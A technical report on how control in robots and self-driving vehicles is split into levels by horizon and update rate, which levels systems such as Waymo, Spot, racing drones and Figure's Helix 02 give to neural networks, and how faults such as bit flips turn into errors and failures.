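# Neural networks in the control levels of robots and vehicles, and what their faults do at each level

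## How control is divided into levels

Robots and self-driving vehicles run several controllers at once, arranged in levels. The lowest level sets motor current or brake pressure hundreds of times a second, while the highest chooses a route that may stay in use for an hour. Engineers have divided control this way since at least the Apollo programme, long before neural networks took over parts of the work. The division now matters for safety because the time left to correct a wrong output depends on which level produced it.

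### Feedback, references and policies

The basic operation is feedback control. A controller compares a measured quantity with its intended value, called the reference, and sends a correction to an actuator, which is any part that turns a signal into force or motion, such as a motor, brake or rudder. In cruise control, for example, the driver sets a reference of 100 km/h, the car measures 97, and the controller opens the throttle a little. A moment later the car measures its speed again, and the new measurement includes the effect of the last correction. A controller that sends a prepared sequence of commands without measuring the result works in open loop.

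*The Rational Behavior Model* (Byrnes, 1993), a dissertation on software for underwater robots, names two jobs for which feedback is ideal: holding a quantity steady against disturbances and following a changing command. Both jobs need a reference supplied by something else, and most of what follows concerns where references come from.

A policy is a rule that turns what a machine currently measures or estimates into an action. The cruise controller's formula is a policy that an engineer wrote by hand. A neural network, which is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units, can also serve as a policy. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result through a fixed curve. Training sets the weights, which number from thousands to billions, by adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs match recorded examples or score well in trial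 runs. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The terms "policy" and "learned component" apply at any time scale, whether a network computes a joint torque every few milliseconds or a delivery plan once a morning.

### Why slow deliberation and fast correction are separate

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Hierarchical Control*, proposes a stack of controllers in which each one treats everything beneath it as a body to command. The simplest design would instead feed all sensor data into one description of the world, which a single reasoning program would use to command the motors. The book rejects this design chiefly because a program reasoning about distant goals would be too slow to react to an obstacle half a metre away. In its example of a delivery robot, only the top controller has the list of named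 places, and it passes down just the coordinates of the next place and a limit of 200 steps. The middle controller steers toward those coordinates and turns left whenever its whisker sensor, whose readings the top controller does not receive, touches something.

*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) explains in detail why the split works. It begins with the division into guidance, navigation and control, using a diagram from the Apollo mission documents and the example of an aircraft. Guidance computes a trajectory from the present position to the goal. Control moves the rudder, flaps and throttle to follow that trajectory and keep the aircraft stable. Navigation estimates where the aircraft is and how it is moving. Guidance passes a reference trajectory down to control, which passes back the deviation from it. Control has to run fast because an unstable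 aircraft quickly departs from its course, and this speed limits it to rules that a computer can evaluate almost instantly. Guidance solves a much longer problem and can run more slowly.

From this case they generalise to three stages. Decision making chooses among discrete options at the slowest rate, trajectory planning turns the choice into a path through space and time, and feedback control tracks the path at the fastest rate. (They call these stages layers and keep the word "level" for hardware; research on driving mostly uses "level" for the stages themselves.)

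The mathematical version starts with the single problem of finding a policy u(x), where x is the machine's state, such that the motion obeys the physics ẋ = f(x, u), keeps x and u within safe limits, and satisfies a task written in formal logic. This problem is usually intractable when solved whole, so it is split into levels. In the running example, a wheeled robot in a square two units wide must first enter a small circle at the centre and then reach the upper right corner.

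1. Decision making divides the square into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and searches for a sequence of moves (up, down, left, right, stay) that satisfies the task. It assumes that the robot can carry out any move.
2. Trajectory planning takes the centres of the chosen cells as waypoints and computes a smooth reference r through them, using a simplified model that leaves out the robot's heading. It keeps r a margin of 0.05 inside the limits.
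3. Feedback control drives the wheels so as to shrink the deviation x − r.

The original problem requires the motion to match the plan exactly. Each split drops that requirement and leaves the next stage down to handle the difference. With a margin of 0.05, the planned path is safe only as long as feedback control keeps the robot within that distance of it.

That bottom stage is often very simple. For a robot joint at measured position q with reference r, the usual rule has the form

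u = u_ff − K_P (q − r) − K_D (q̇ − ṙ)

where u is the command to the motor, u_ff is a part computed in advance from the planned motion, and a dot marks a rate of change. The K_P term pulls the joint toward its reference as a spring would, and the K_D term damps any difference in speed. Apart from u_ff, the rule uses only the deviation, so it needs no model of the robot's body, and the electronics of each motor can run it more than 1,000 times a second. Robots are strongly nonlinear machines, for which so crude a rule ought to be a poor match. Matni and colleagues attribute its success to the fast rate and to the planner above it.

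They also derive what delay costs. Suppose that a deviation multiplies by a factor a at every time step, that a disturbance of size up to 1 arrives at every step, that a correction takes effect T steps after the disturbance, and that the controller can send its actuator R bits per step. The smallest worst-case deviation that any controller can achieve is then

1 + |a| + … + |a|^(T−1) + |a|^T / (2^R − |a|)

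provided that |a| is less than 2^R. The first terms come from delay and the last from limited precision. For a deviation that grows by a tenth per step (a = 1.1) and ample precision, a delay of one step gives a worst case of 1. Ten steps give about 16, and fifty steps about 1,160. No amount of cleverness in the controller lowers these figures. When the machine detects the disturbance early enough to act before it arrives, the delay terms vanish and 1 / (2^R − |a|) remains, which shrinks toward zero as precision rises. Bumps therefore call for speed, even at the price of coarseness, while bends that a camera picks up in advance call for precision and leave time for it. One controller would have to compromise between the two.

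The formula was originally meant for the human nervous system, where reflexes handle bumps and vision handles the trail. In a mountain-biking game, volunteers steered through bumps alone, bends alone, and both together. Their deviation in the combined condition correlated at 0.57 with the sum of their deviations in the other two, which moderately supports the idea that the two loops' deviations simply add.

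A test on the walking robot ANYmal compared the levels more directly. The robot had to place its feet on stepping stones, and engineers enforced this constraint in the planner, in the real-time controller, or in both. With the constraint in both, the robot missed no stones in 140 steps. It missed five times with the constraint only in the real-time controller and six times with it only in the planner. Both single-level versions did worse than the combination, but the counts are too small to rank them against each other.

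Planners can predict far ahead because their models leave out most of the machine. One four-legged robot in the same review has a state of 36 numbers, and its planner worked with 10. The simple model is valid only while the feedback stage below the planner makes the real robot behave like it, and it fails when a plan requires more than that stage can track.

### The five levels

Control levels are distinguished by their horizon, which is how far into the future a level's decision is meant to hold, and their update rate, which is how often the level renews its output. The type of output usually varies with these two measures, from discrete choices and lists at the top to continuous forces and angles at the bottom. How many levels a machine should have is a matter of convention. Matni and colleagues treat the number as an open question, and their stages can nest inside one another.

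For cars, five is a convenient number. Stolz (2020), in *Selected Topics of Control & Dynamic Systems*, a lecture on automated driving at Graz University of Technology, divides the software into mission planning, behavioural planning, trajectory planning, trajectory tracking and actuator control. The same five stages, under names that also suit drones and legged robots, are these:

| Level | Typical horizon | Typical renewal | Output |
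|---|---|---|---|
| Route and task planning | Minutes to hours, often the whole trip | On an event, such as leaving the route | Roads, waypoints or subtasks in order |
| Manoeuvre decision | One manoeuvre, from a few seconds to a minute | Every few seconds or on an event | One option from a list: yield, overtake, pull over |
| Trajectory planning | 1 to 10 seconds | Every 0.1 to 0.5 seconds | Position and speed for each moment ahead |
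| Path tracking | Up to 0.5 seconds | Every 10 to 50 milliseconds | Steering and acceleration requests |
| Motor control | Up to 50 milliseconds | Every 1 to 5 milliseconds | Motor torque, brake pressure, joint force |

The horizons for path tracking and trajectory planning come from Stolz's lecture, which includes no update rates. Most of the rates come from *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Albus, 2002), which describes a design for off-road military vehicles. This report widens the ranges at the fast end because present-day planners and motor controllers often run several times faster.

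Albus made it a rule that each level plans about ten times as far ahead as the level below it and updates its output about one-tenth as often. The lowest level in his design plans 50 milliseconds ahead and updates every 5 milliseconds. The second plans 500 milliseconds ahead and updates every 50, the third plans 5 seconds ahead and updates every half second, and the fourth plans one minute ahead and updates every 5 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the 5-second plan covers 50 metres and the one-minute plan covers 600, which he rounds to 500.

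Each level replaces its plan after completing roughly a tenth of it, so it almost never carries out the later part. The lowest level issues 1,000 commands in the 5 seconds between outputs of the vehicle level. The tenfold ratio is a design choice, not a measurement. The engineers had more or less completed only the three lowest levels on the test vehicles, which regularly crossed more than a kilometre of woods, fields and brush without human help.

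A robotaxi trip uses all five levels. When a passenger books a ride across town, route and task planning searches the street map and returns a list of roads and lanes for the next 25 minutes. It runs again only if the car leaves the route or a road turns out to be closed.

Six minutes into the ride, a delivery van blocks the lane. The manoeuvre decision level outputs "wait" because a cyclist is coming the other way, then "pass" a few seconds later when the cyclist has gone. Trajectory planning computes a curve for the next eight seconds that takes the car around the van at 20 km/h with a metre of clearance, and recomputes it many times before the car has passed. Path tracking measures the car 12 centimetres to the right of the curve and requests one more degree of steering to the left. Motor control converts that request into a current in the steering motor and adjusts the current about every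 millisecond until the measured steering angle matches the requested one.

Information also travels upward. If the road is slippery and the car drifts wide, the next curve starts from the car's actual position. If no curve fits between the van and oncoming traffic, trajectory planning reports this to manoeuvre decision, which returns to waiting.

### Perception as a supplier

Perception estimates the machine's own state and surroundings from its sensors, and several control levels use those estimates. The table omits it because, although it has an update rate, it issues no commands and passes no reference to another component. In the robotaxi, manoeuvre decision needs the cyclist recognised as a cyclist, trajectory planning needs the van's outline in metres, and path tracking needs the car's own position to within centimetres. A forecast of where the cyclist will be in three seconds has a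 horizon, but it is still an estimate that other components may act on.

In the aircraft scheme of Matni and colleagues, navigation relates to the other parts in the same way, since both guidance and control depend on it. (Car engineers, however, often use "navigation" to mean choosing a route, which is a level.) Matni and colleagues suggest that different sensors naturally suit different stages. Cameras and laser scanners, which can show what an object is, serve decision making. Position estimates built from camera images and maps serve trajectory planning, and gyroscopes and accelerometers serve feedback control. Albus also drew sensory processing as separate from planning, and repeated it at every level, with coarser resolution and wider range toward the top.

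An error in an estimate that several levels share can affect all of them at once, whereas a bad output from the manoeuvre decision level reaches the lower levels only as a command.

### Where the scheme came from, and its rival

One version of the hierarchy came from research on human drivers. Task analyses around 1970 had broken driving into as many as 1,700 subtasks, with no agreed way to order them. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon proposed three levels: strategic (planning the trip), tactical (manoeuvring among other traffic) and operational (steering, braking and accelerating). The German engineer Edmund Donges had proposed a similar division in 1982, into navigation, guidance and stabilisation. The engineering body SAE International still uses Michon's three terms to classify driving tasks. In the five-level scheme, route and task planning is strategic, manoeuvre decision and much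 of trajectory planning are tactical, and path tracking and motor control are operational.

A second line of development came from robotics. Albus's Real-time Control System began as a controller for laboratory robot arms, and the 2002 vehicle design is a late version of it. Albus, Barbera and Schlenoff trace the system to a theoretical model of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates fine movement, and describe how it spread over three decades to machine tools, factory automation and autonomous vehicles.

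Other roboticists settled on the three-layer architecture, associated with R. James Firby. It has a feedback controller at the bottom, a middle layer that carries out plans and reacts to events, and a slow planner at the top. Byrnes built a related design for an autonomous submarine, with strategic, tactical and execution levels, each written in a different style of programming. The top level used logical rules, so a mission specialist could change the mission without changing the code below. Byrnes tested the design in computer simulation.

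In 1986 Rodney Brooks proposed a different division of control, the subsumption architecture, in which each level is a behaviour. The lowest behaviour might be avoiding objects, the next wandering, and the third exploring. All run in parallel, and each receives sensor signals directly and can produce motor commands. The architecture has no central planner or shared model of the world. A higher behaviour takes over by suppressing a lower one's signals, so it intervenes in activity already under way, whereas a level in a hierarchy like Albus's sets goals for the level below in advance.

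The design let robots react quickly, and engineers could test each behaviour on the real robot before adding another. With many behaviours, it was much harder to arrange the suppression so that the right one prevailed, and without memory or maps the robots could hardly follow a long plan. The hierarchy became the usual pattern for vehicles. Single neural networks that replace several levels have again raised Brooks's question of whether sensing should connect directly to action.

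### Emergency braking as a test case

Horizon, update rate and kind of output usually point to the same level, but in automatic emergency braking they point to three different ones. The output is discrete, to brake hard or not, which resembles manoeuvre decision. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 1.7 seconds and 12 metres, so the decision concerns the next second or two, which is at the lower edge of trajectory planning. To be of use, the system has to repeat its check many times a second, an update rate that belongs with path tracking.

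Time is a better guide to the levels here than type of output, which would group pulling over with full braking because both are discrete choices. Pulling over takes tens of seconds, during which the car can measure the result and the software can change its output. A needless full brake at speed may cause a rear-end collision before any slower component has produced its next output.

Studies of human drivers similarly suggest that an emergency stop differs from ordinary speed control in more than force. Markkula (2014) notes in a review that most models of routine driving assume drivers continuously adjust steering and pedals in response to feedback, after a constant delay of about 0.2 seconds. Typical models of near-accidents instead assume a single open-loop braking or steering movement, with a shape that many feedback models have trouble reproducing.

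Stolz draws emergency braking outside the five levels, as a safety override next to electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to stop a skid. The car's control is hierarchical, but the override has the structure of Brooks's design, with a short path from sensor to brake that suppresses the planner's current command.

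## Which levels are given to neural networks

Engineers use neural networks at different control levels in different machines. In self-driving cars, networks were first used for perception and later for trajectory planning, while classical controllers, which use rules or algorithms that engineers write and tune by hand, still do most of the path tracking. In legged robots, networks were used early on for balance and leg motion, often beneath hand-written software that chose where to walk. Racing drones have flown with both arrangements, and one humanoid robot now has a network at every level.

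### Cars

The robotaxi company Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project, before deep learning was common. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company first relied on many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to detect when a traffic light turned green. It gradually replaced them with fewer, larger models.

By late 2025, neural networks were handling a substantial part of planning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that combines camera, laser and radar data, and a slower vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) that interprets rare scenes. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. A separate onboard monitor then checks the trajectory. The slower model can also affect the route,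 for example by signaling that the car should turn around when a vehicle is burning ahead, even if the lanes are clear.

Autoware, a widely used open-source driving program, shows what lies underneath. Autoware offers a learned trajectory planner that takes account of obstacles, the lane map, traffic signals and speed limits. Autoware's *Planning component design* keeps route planning in a separate component. Path tracking, according to Autoware's *Control component design*, uses two classical methods by default:

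- For speed, it uses a PID controller (proportional-integral-derivative). This is the spring-and-damper rule for robot joints with one more term, which grows for as long as a deviation lasts. The extra term keeps a steady slope from leaving the car permanently slow.
- For steering, it uses model predictive control (MPC). The controller predicts from a model of the car where different command sequences would lead, picks the sequence with the lowest cost, applies only its first command and then repeats the calculation.

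Lookup tables convert the requested acceleration into pedal positions. Autoware leaves anti-lock braking and stability control to the car manufacturer's built-in systems.

Other driving software makes similar choices. *APIKS* (2025), a framework for building and testing automated driving functions, combines PID speed control with a steering rule called the Stanley controller, whose usual form is

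δ = ψ + arctan(k e / v)

where δ is the steering angle, ψ the angle between the car and the path, e the sideways deviation, v the speed and k a constant. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Navigation with a Clothoid-Based Lateral Controller* (2026) still lists PID among the widely used methods for steering.

Researchers have also trained networks for path tracking. *Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration* (2025) used a classical controller to provide demonstrations for a learned one. Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, usually in simulation. The network tries actions, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts its weights to favour actions that score better. This method has had its clearest success in cars at the limit of tyre grip. The review *Race to Recovery* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning has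 surpassed MPC in racing and drifting, and cites a network that set superhuman lap times in the racing simulator Gran Turismo.

### Legged robots

Until about 2020, controllers for walking on rough ground were mostly state machines, programs that detect events such as a foot touching down or slipping and then switch to a prepared motion or reflex. They detected these events using hand-tuned thresholds, which became unreliable in mud, snow and vegetation. Each new kind of ground required more cases in the program.

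*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) replaced all this with one network on the four-legged robot ANYmal. The network received a history of measurements from the joints and from a motion sensor in the body, but no camera images. Direct reinforcement learning failed because the robot rarely did well enough on rough ground to learn from its score. The researchers therefore first trained a teacher network with exact data on the simulated terrain and each foot's contact with it. They then trained a student network to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from the real robot's sensors.

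With the learned controller, the robot averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, compared with 0.20 on both for the earlier classical controller. These averages overstate the classical controller's performance because they exclude the times it fell and an operator had to reset it. With a 10-kilogram load that never appeared in training, the learned controller climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, while the classical one climbed none. The network also lifted a trapped foot higher to clear an obstacle, a reflex that nobody had programmed.

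Team CERBERUS soon gave the design a harder test in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots search tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves. According to *CERBERUS* (2022), the team started with a model-based walking controller. In the tunnel round, corrupted terrain maps caused this controller to take wrong actions, which stopped a robot from continuing. For the urban round, the team switched to the network of Lee and colleagues, which drove two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure. The levels above the network remained classical. An exploration planner or a human supervisor chose the waypoints, and a path-tracking module steered the robot toward them.

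For the final, the team switched to a successor that also used a terrain map. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that this controller was trained with deliberate distractions so that the robot would stop relying on the map when it became unreliable. According to *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), the new controller also simplified the levels above it, because navigation planners no longer had to identify the type of ground or switch modes.

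Makers of commercial robots adopted neural networks more cautiously. For a long time, Boston Dynamics' four-legged inspection robot, Spot, walked using MPC alone. In under a millisecond, the controller evaluated dozens of predictions, each with a different pattern of steps, and chose the one that scored best on a hand-written function. According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, the robot went hundreds of hours between falls, but the parallel calculations used a lot of computing power and every change to the scoring function risked making some other situation worse. The company trained a network to take over the strategic part of the problem and kept a single MPC underneath. It acknowledges that the whole controller therefore inherits the limits of the MPC's model. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) reports that, with a learned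 policy that had joint-level access, the same robot ran at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times the top speed of the default controller.

### Racing drones

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its policy is a network with two layers of 128 units. The network receives the drone's estimated position, speed and attitude, the location of the next gate's corners, and its own previous action. It outputs the total thrust and the turn rate about each of three axes. A classical PID controller in Betaflight, the open-source software that many hobby drones use, converts these into commands for the four motors.

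Human racing pilots send the same four quantities with their control sticks. Kaufmann and colleagues chose them because earlier work had found that they combine agility with reliable transfer from simulation to a real drone. The transfer may be reliable because the PID loop measures the turn rate and corrects for motors that behave differently from the simulated ones.

At full power, the drone can receive less thrust than the policy requested, because Betaflight's inner loop gives priority to turn rate and scales all the motor signals down when the motors reach their limit. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) removed the inner loop in *MonoRace* because a traditional controller becomes unpredictable near saturation. Their network has three layers of 64 units, runs 500 times a second on the drone's small flight-control chip, and commands each motor directly. It can take the command from zero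 to full throttle in 2 milliseconds. In April 2025 the drone beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi, and it reached 28 metres per second on the track.

Neural networks could control motors directly much earlier. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes an early network that steadied a drone thrown upside down at 5 metres per second and computed each command in 7 microseconds. Earlier networks of the MonoRace type relied on external cameras that tracked the drone precisely. Bahnam and colleagues had to make theirs work with one onboard camera and a motion sensor that overloaded in sharp turns. They kept perception separate from control, using one network to find the gates in the image and a classical filter to estimate the drone's position. *SkyDreamer* (2025) combines more of these steps in a single policy, which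 turns the outlines of gates in the camera image into motor commands.

### Humanoids

The American company Figure introduced its learned hierarchy in two steps. The first, *Helix* (2025), controlled only the upper body, using two networks. System 2, a vision-language model with 7 billion weights, processed camera images and a command in ordinary language 7 to 9 times a second. It output a latent vector, a list of numbers whose meaning comes only from training. System 1, with 80 million weights, combined the latest vector with fresh images and set targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. Figure trained the two together, so corrections to System 1's movements also adjusted System 2.

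Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, extended the design to the whole body:

1. System 2 interprets the scene and puts behaviours in order. It can handle an instruction such as carrying bowls to the counter without planning any footsteps.
2. System 1 receives the latent vector together with data from head cameras, palm cameras, touch sensors and the joints. It outputs a target for every joint, legs included, 200 times a second.
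3. System 0, a new network with 10 million weights, turns those targets into actuator commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced.

Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, in over 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. Figure calls Helix 02 a single neural system, but it keeps the classical separation of time scales. The ratios between its levels fall on either side of Albus's tenfold ratio. System 0 runs five times as often as System 1, and in the first Helix, System 1 ran about 25 times as often as System 2.

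In the main demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, taking 61 actions without help. As The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes, Figure gave no error rates and did not disclose how many attempts the film took. The run shows that a hierarchy of networks can complete a long household task, but not how reliably it does so.

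Several other humanoids of 2026 have networks at more than one level. Researchers at ETH Zurich gave a Unitree G1 robot a learned planner that chooses where nine body parts, including the knees, elbows and pelvis, should touch the surroundings. A learned controller then coordinates the joints to reach those points. The researchers trained the joint controller first, using 13.2 minutes of human motion, and then trained both networks together. UA.News' *Swiss researchers have taught a humanoid robot to climb ladders* reports an average success rate of 92.5% on eight simulated obstacle courses, against 58.8% for the comparison method. The real robot also climbed ladders and recovered from falls.

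Assodigitale's *NVIDIA presenta SONIC, una rete neurale per controllare i robot umanoidi* (2026) describes SONIC, a single NVIDIA network that controls a robot's head, arms, torso and legs. It replaces side-by-side controllers for balance, walking and gestures, to avoid conflicts when the robot changes from one activity to another. For the Booster T1, researchers trained perception and motion control together for playing football. Booster Robotics (2026), which makes the robot, reports a kicking success rate of about 90% from positions near the goal.

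X-Humanoid (2026) describes a more traditional division in its Tien Kung 3.0 robot. A high-level system interprets the surroundings and decides on tasks, and a low-level system generates and executes the motion. The robot won an autonomous obstacle competition in Beijing in April, and the company wants to use it in chemical plants and firefighting.

### Three forms of use

A level can include a network without being wholly learned. If x is the machine's state, u the command and θ the trained weights, the simplest form makes the network the whole controller:

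u = π_θ(x)

MonoRace and System 0 both work this way. A network can be the whole controller at one level without being the controller at every level. In Swift, for example, the policy does all the planning and tracking, but the motor control beneath it is classical.

In the second form, a classical controller computes a command u_c and the network adds a limited correction:

u = u_c(x) + Δ_θ(x), with |Δ_θ(x)| ≤ b

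The bound b caps how far the network can move the command. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) applies such limits to the references of a four-legged robot. Its network can change the body's reference speed by at most 0.5 metres per second in each horizontal direction, and its reference height by at most 5 centimetres. The network also shifts the planned footholds. It produces new values 100 times a second, and the classical controller uses each set for five of its own updates. The design is a mixture, since the network adjusts these references but sets the desired forces on the standing feet outright.

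The third form keeps a classical algorithm in charge and gives the network one of its ingredients. MPC and many planners choose a sequence of commands that solves

minimise Σ c(x_k, u_k), subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)

where c is the cost of each step and f the model that predicts the next state. A network can supply part of either. For f, engineers have trained networks on flight data to predict the difference between a drone's physical model and its real motion. The review of drone models credits this method with more accurate landings. It also describes Neural-Fly, which adapts such a learned component during flight and kept a drone stable in winds above 12 metres per second.

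The example for c is ArtPlanner, a classical planner that guided four ANYmals in the final of the Subterranean Challenge (Wellhausen and Hutter, 2023). It samples possible body positions and connects them into a graph. One learned component scores where a foot can safely step, and another, trained in simulation, estimates the time and risk of moving between positions. The planner then searches the graph for a path. It ran for 90 minutes of autonomous operation without a planning failure.

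Networks can also tune a classical controller. *RNN-based linear parameter varying adaptive model predictive control for autonomous driving* (2025) describes work on path tracking in which networks replaced the lookup table used to adapt a model predictive controller, so that the controller could also adapt to conditions outside the table.

### Why the pattern differs between machines

**Physical models.** We might expect engineers to keep classical control wherever they can predict the machine well. Simple geometry closely describes a car's motion at moderate speed on a dry road, but no formula that a controller can evaluate in time describes a foot in mud. *RoboDreamer* (2026) describes model-based control of a humanoid's whole body as precise, but laborious to fit to a particular robot and fragile when something happens that the model doesn't cover. The success of learning in cars at the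 limit of grip also fits this expectation.

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, examined the question with drones. They designed two classical controllers and one network using the same simple model of a drone, then tested all three on that model, in a more detailed simulation and on a real drone. The first classical controller followed a fastest-possible trajectory computed in advance. The second, called contouring control, balanced progress along a reference path against deviation from it. Their success rates were:

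| Test | Fixed trajectory | Contouring control | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, with variations | 44% | 76% | 100% |
| Detailed simulation | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% | 85% |

A poor model clearly hurt the classical controllers more. Song and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning was simply the better optimisation method by training a network to follow the same fixed trajectory as MPC. The network tracked it less accurately than MPC, and both failed in the detailed simulation. A network rewarded for progress through the gates passed every gate, even when the drone's properties were not varied during training.

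The advantage therefore came from removing the trajectory that one level passes to the next. The fastest possible trajectory uses all the available thrust, so a drone that falls slightly behind has no reserve to catch up. A network that aims only for the next gate can take a different path to it. Earlier researchers made the classical method work on a real drone by planning with less thrust than the motors could deliver. Every flight succeeded, but a lap took 6.12 seconds, compared with 5.35 for the network. A racing team cannot accept the slower lap, but a passenger car loses little by staying well within its limits, which favours classical path tracking.

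Learned controllers also depend on physical models, because most of them train in simulators. Lee and colleagues trained their controller in a simulator with only rigid ground, yet their robot walked through mud and snow. A training simulator has to provide sufficiently varied practice, whereas MPC needs a model simple enough to optimise while the robot moves. Boston Dynamics makes a similar distinction, and recommends reinforcement learning where conditions are easy to simulate but a good strategy is hard to write down.

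**Training data.** Cars collect data for perception and prediction as they drive. A recording of traffic already shows what each road user did next, and the human driver's path can serve as an example for planning. Waymo now has far more data from driverless operation than from human drivers. At the lower levels, the data come mostly from simulation. Swift's policy trained on 100 million simulated steps in 50 minutes. The researchers then refined the simulator with about 50 seconds of real flight.

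The available data helps explain why networks entered at these two places. Recordings provide data for the car's upper levels, and simulators provide it for the robot's lower levels. Data supply does not explain why path tracking in cars stayed classical, because every trip yields recordings of how a car responds to steering and braking. Autoware already uses such recordings to calibrate its pedal tables.

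**Computing time.** A controller that runs 1,000 times a second has a millisecond for each decision, which rules out a vision-language model on any computer that a robot can carry. Smaller networks can still be used. The MonoRace policy has roughly 10,000 weights and fits on a cheap, low-power chip. Networks can also take less time than classical optimisation, because the heavy computation happens during training. Spot's learned policy, for example, removed the need to run many MPC calculations in parallel.

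Computing time does affect the size of the network at each level. In the first Helix, the number of weights multiplied by decisions per second is about 56 billion for System 2 and 16 billion for System 1. In Helix 02, it is about 10 billion for System 0. The largest of these networks has 700 times as many weights as the smallest, but the products differ by less than a factor of six. This comparison is rough, since the amount of calculation also depends on the size of the input. Waymo trains large models and then uses them to train smaller ones that can run on board its cars. At the top level, a decision may stand for hours, so there is time to run even a very large model, as in the AI-planned drives of a Mars rover.

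**Verification.** A handbook summary at roboticlab.eu recommends classical control at the lowest level, where its stability and transparency make certification easier, and AI for higher-level decisions. Cars are largely built this way. A second program can also check a learned trajectory before the car follows it, because the trajectory consists of positions and speeds that can be compared with the road and the obstacles. Waymo keeps explicit descriptions of objects and lanes inside its model partly to allow such checks. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing purely end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that such networks did not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as Axios also notes.

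In legged robots and drones, neural networks often control the level that the handbook reserves for classical methods. Much of the difference probably comes from how serious a failure is. A racing drone that crashes loses some parts, and a fall by Spot usually requires a repair or a visit from an operator. Falls are also frequent enough to count. Boston Dynamics runs its test robots for more than 2,000 hours a week, so with hundreds of hours between falls it can expect several each week. It recreates them in simulation for the next round of training. Developers can't compare two steering controllers by counting serious car crashes, which are far too rare.

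Spot suggests that the choice of controller depends on the quality of the available models as well as on ease of verification. It is a commercial product that customers expect to stay upright, so Boston Dynamics had reason to keep the old controller, which was reliable and easier to inspect. The company added learning because the engineers could not model or write rules for conditions such as greasy floors, but it kept the MPC for the part that the MPC handled well. In cars, both considerations favor a classical controller for path tracking, because simple models work in normal driving and a classical controller is easier to certify. The two considerations conflict in trajectory planning, where nobody has a formula for how pedestrians and drivers will respond, so developers accepted the network and added a check.

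The table shows the resulting placement in some of these systems. A dash marks a level that the developer's account does not specify.

| System | Route and task planning | Manoeuvre decision and trajectory planning | Path tracking | Motor control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | — | Learned, with a separate monitor | — | — |
| Autoware with learned planner | Classical | Learned | Classical (MPC and PID) | Classical, from the car's manufacturer |
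| ANYmal in the Subterranean Challenge | Classical planner or human supervisor | Classical search with learned costs (final) | Classical | Learned |
| Spot, version 4.0 | — | Learned | Classical (MPC) | Classical |
| Swift | Fixed order of gates | Learned | Learned, same network | Classical (PID) |
| MonoRace | Fixed order of gates | Learned | Learned, same network | Learned, same network |
| Unitree G1 with contact planner | Goal from the user | Learned | Learned | Learned, same network as path tracking |
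| Helix 02 | Learned (System 2) | Learned (Systems 2 and 1) | Learned (System 1) | Learned (System 0) |

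## What a fault is and how fast its effects grow

A steering command that is wrong by half a degree can take a car out of its lane in under a second, or it can have no effect a passenger would notice. This depends mainly on how long the error lasts and whether the car's other controllers correct it. Both factors differ between control levels, so comparing the levels requires exact terms for faults and some arithmetic to show how fast their effects grow.

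### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. At a control level, the fault lies inside a component, the error is the wrong value it produces, and the failure is the harm or lost function that may follow.

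Suppose a cosmic ray flips one bit in a steering computer. The flipped bit is the fault. The computer then requests 5 degrees of steering instead of 0.5, which is the error. If the car leaves its lane as a result, that is the failure. ISO (2018) covers the same progression in the guideline part of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics.

The progression often stops early. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. An error can disappear if the program never uses the wrong value or if a new value overwrites it. Overwriting protects motor control in particular because of its high update rate.

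The progression also repeats from component to component. When the trajectory planner outputs a path through a parked car, the planner has failed. For the vehicle as a whole, the path is still only an error, and a monitor may reject it before the vehicle moves.

### Four kinds of fault

A bit flip is a hardware fault that changes a stored or computed binary digit. Radiation and temperature changes are common causes. The effect depends on which digit changes. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last digit of the number 0.5 changes it by 0.00000006. Flipping the leading digit of its exponent turns it into about 170 trillion trillion trillion, and flipping its sign digit makes it −0.5.

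Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, distinguish two effects of bit flips. Some flips make a program hang or crash, which the computer detects and can usually fix by restarting the program. Others cause silent data corruption, in which the program keeps running with a wrong value; for example, a command to brake becomes a command to accelerate. The study assumes that error-correcting codes protect the memory and caches, so it considers flips in the processor itself. Planning and control were more sensitive to these flips than perception.

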